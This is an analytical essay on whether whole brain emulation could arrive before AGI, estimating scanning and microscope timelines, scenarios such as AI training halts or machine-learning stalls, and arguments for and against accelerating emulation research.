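*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) discusses when emulation could arrive relative to superintelligence and whether it would matter. One common argument is that even very capable AI would need at least about a year to emulate a human. AI could do the computational steps almost immediately, but the laboratory work would take longer because much of it has to be done in sequence. Researchers need rules for plasticity before they can judge a mouse emulation, and they would want a working mouse emulation before cutting up a human brain.

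The minimum delay is roughly

$$t_{\text{rules}} + t_{\text{mouse}} + t_{\text{preparation}} + \frac{W}{M}$$

where $W$ is the scanning work in microscope-years and $M$ is the number of microscopes. Suppose the rules take three months (one batch of slow-growing neurons), the mouse takes two and preparing the human tissue takes one. With the fast expansion microscopy that engineers hope for, $W$ is about 16,000. With 16,000 microscopes, the total is 18 months. With 64,000, it is nine months, but manufacturers would first have to build far more microscopes than they do now.

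These figures assume that everything works the first time. Testing would add to them, because errors in plasticity can take months to show. If emulations can run at no more than about five times human speed, testing one over a simulated year takes at least ten weeks.

The argument has several weak points:

- **It starts the clock at AGI.** If AGI arrives in 2050, researchers may already have the rules, a mouse emulation and a stock of microscopes. The delay could then be much less than a year, or emulation could even come first. This is the weakest step, because the argument treats the preparation done before AGI as negligible.
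- **It assumes laboratory experiments are unavoidable.** AI might work out the rules of plasticity by simulating the molecules in a synapse. This is currently far more expensive than an experiment, but better algorithms could change that.
- **It assumes nobody finds a better way to scan.** That seems fairly safe. Any method has to collect details about 15 nanometres across from more than a million cubic millimetres of tissue, and light doesn't travel far enough through a living brain.
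- **It assumes very capable AI and a lot of money.** An AI that merely matches human researchers wouldn't make every intellectual step instantaneous. Its owners would also need a reason to spend billions of dollars on an emulation when they already had AGI.

If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, the last of these matters most. Hardly any of the groundwork will exist by then, so a delay of several years seems more likely than a delay of one year. Educating a generic emulation could then add more years.

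### What could reverse the order

#### AI-scale funding for emulation

Money could buy enough microscopes and let teams work on several species at once, but each stage would still depend on the one before. Schons's estimate of three to eight years for an insect emulation already assumes about $100 million of funding. If unlimited money then cut the mouse and human stages to five years each, the first human emulation would arrive between 2039 and 2044, which is before AGI only on the slower AGI forecasts.

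A large investment in neuroscience might also go towards something other than emulation. A company called Flourish has reportedly raised $500 million to look for the brain's core algorithm. If it found one, the result would be neuromorphic AGI, with no need to copy a whole brain.

#### A lasting halt to AI training

For emulation to arrive first, a halt to machine learning would have to last longer than emulation takes to develop, which is more than 20 years on Schons's dates. A halt with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 36% chance of lasting 20 years, which falls to 12% if the yearly chance of collapse is 10%. The longest pause any company has announced so far is measured in weeks.

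The details of the rules would matter too. UA.News reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, but a limit above human level wouldn't prevent AGI. Amodei wants laws that require risk assessments before each training run and let a regulator block the release of dangerous models. Such laws would slow development but not necessarily stop it.

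A halt would be harder to enforce if emulation research continued. Most proposals rely on controlling large clusters of chips, but a cluster of 45,000 H100s, enough to run one emulation, could also repeat Grok 4's training in about a year. Regulators would have to check what the chips were doing as well as count them. Early emulation work needs far fewer chips, so this would become a serious problem only when human emulation was close.

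#### Machine learning stalls

Current methods might reach a limit before AGI. Yann LeCun, who has founded a company to pursue a different approach, says language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. The best reason to think so is how much data they need. A person can learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples, while a language model trained on more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes may still struggle with a truly new one. If the human ability to learn from so little depends on something in the brain that developers haven't discovered, emulation would copy it without anyone having to understand it.

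But a stall would have to last for decades to put emulation ahead. AI developers would presumably spend that time looking for other methods, and they have far more researchers and money than emulation developers do. A stall would also leave emulation researchers without better AI tools, though existing models can already help with tracing and coding. Of the three scenarios, a stall still seems the most likely to put emulation first, because nobody has to organise it.

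### Should anyone try to speed emulation up?

Some people want emulation to arrive sooner because they think it would be safer than other kinds of AI. An emulation would begin with human values, which nobody knows how to specify for a trained model. Copies of trusted people could supervise AI systems or work on safety, and researchers could study an emulation as a working example of how human values develop. Hanson says a world of emulations would be strange but would contain "much more of what most of us would count as human value". Schons started his research with a similar hope but is now less certain because AI is moving so fast.

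The main objection to emulation research is that it could speed up dangerous AI long before it produced an emulated person. Before researchers can emulate a complete human, they will understand single neurons, then circuits, and perhaps the brain's learning rules. AI developers could use any of these findings without copying the parts of the brain that make people kind or cautious. On this view, emulation research does harm until it is nearly finished, and most projects stop well before then.

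Supporters of emulation can point out that recent AI has taken little from neuroscience, and that the $100 million proposed for an insect emulation is tiny compared with what AI companies spend on research. They can also favour work that seems less useful to AI developers, such as mapping the brain's connections, over work on how the brain learns.

Opponents have a good answer to the first point. Neuroscience has given AI little because neuroscientists don't yet understand much about the brain, so the past is weak evidence about a project that comes close to succeeding. The second point is stronger, but it applies only to part of the work. An emulation without lasting plasticity would be of little use as a trusted colleague, so anyone who wants the benefits of emulation must eventually work out the brain's learning rules, which are also what AI developers most want.

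#### Would an emulation be trustworthy?

Small chemical changes can alter a person's mood, memory and judgement. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for its synapses might therefore resemble someone permanently drugged. If modellers used machine learning to fill the gaps in their data, they might get a mind that worked well but no longer had human values. Even a perfect copy of a good person might change after learning that it could be duplicated, sped up or switched off.

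Supporters only need emulations to be safer than the alternative, not perfect. We have thousands of years of experience with human minds and very little with artificial ones. Still, developers can already inspect and retrain a language model, far more easily than they could an emulation. They can also learn about human values from living people without destroying anyone's brain.

#### Would a faster start help?

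If emulation comes after AGI, the best case for speeding it up is a world in which governments halt AI development and wait for emulations. Suppose the halt has a constant chance $h$ of collapsing each month, and emulation takes $T$ months. Finishing $\Delta$ months earlier helps only if the halt would have collapsed during those months. For small $\Delta$, the probability of this is about

$$h\,\Delta\,e^{-hT},$$

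which is highest when $h = 1/T$ and then equals $\Delta/(eT)$. With $T = 12$ and $\Delta = 1$, it is about 3%. That is the best case, and it still has to be multiplied by the chance that governments impose such a halt and that emulations turn out to be useful. A speed-up of years would matter much more, but nobody has a credible plan for one at current levels of funding.

Both the hopes and the fears about emulation depend on how soon AGI arrives. If machine learning produces AGI in the early 2030s, emulation will probably be too late to help, and research on it will have had little time to yield anything useful to AI developers. If machine learning stalls for decades, emulation has its best chance of coming first, but the risk of its research helping AI developers is also most serious, because they would be looking hardest for ideas from the brain.
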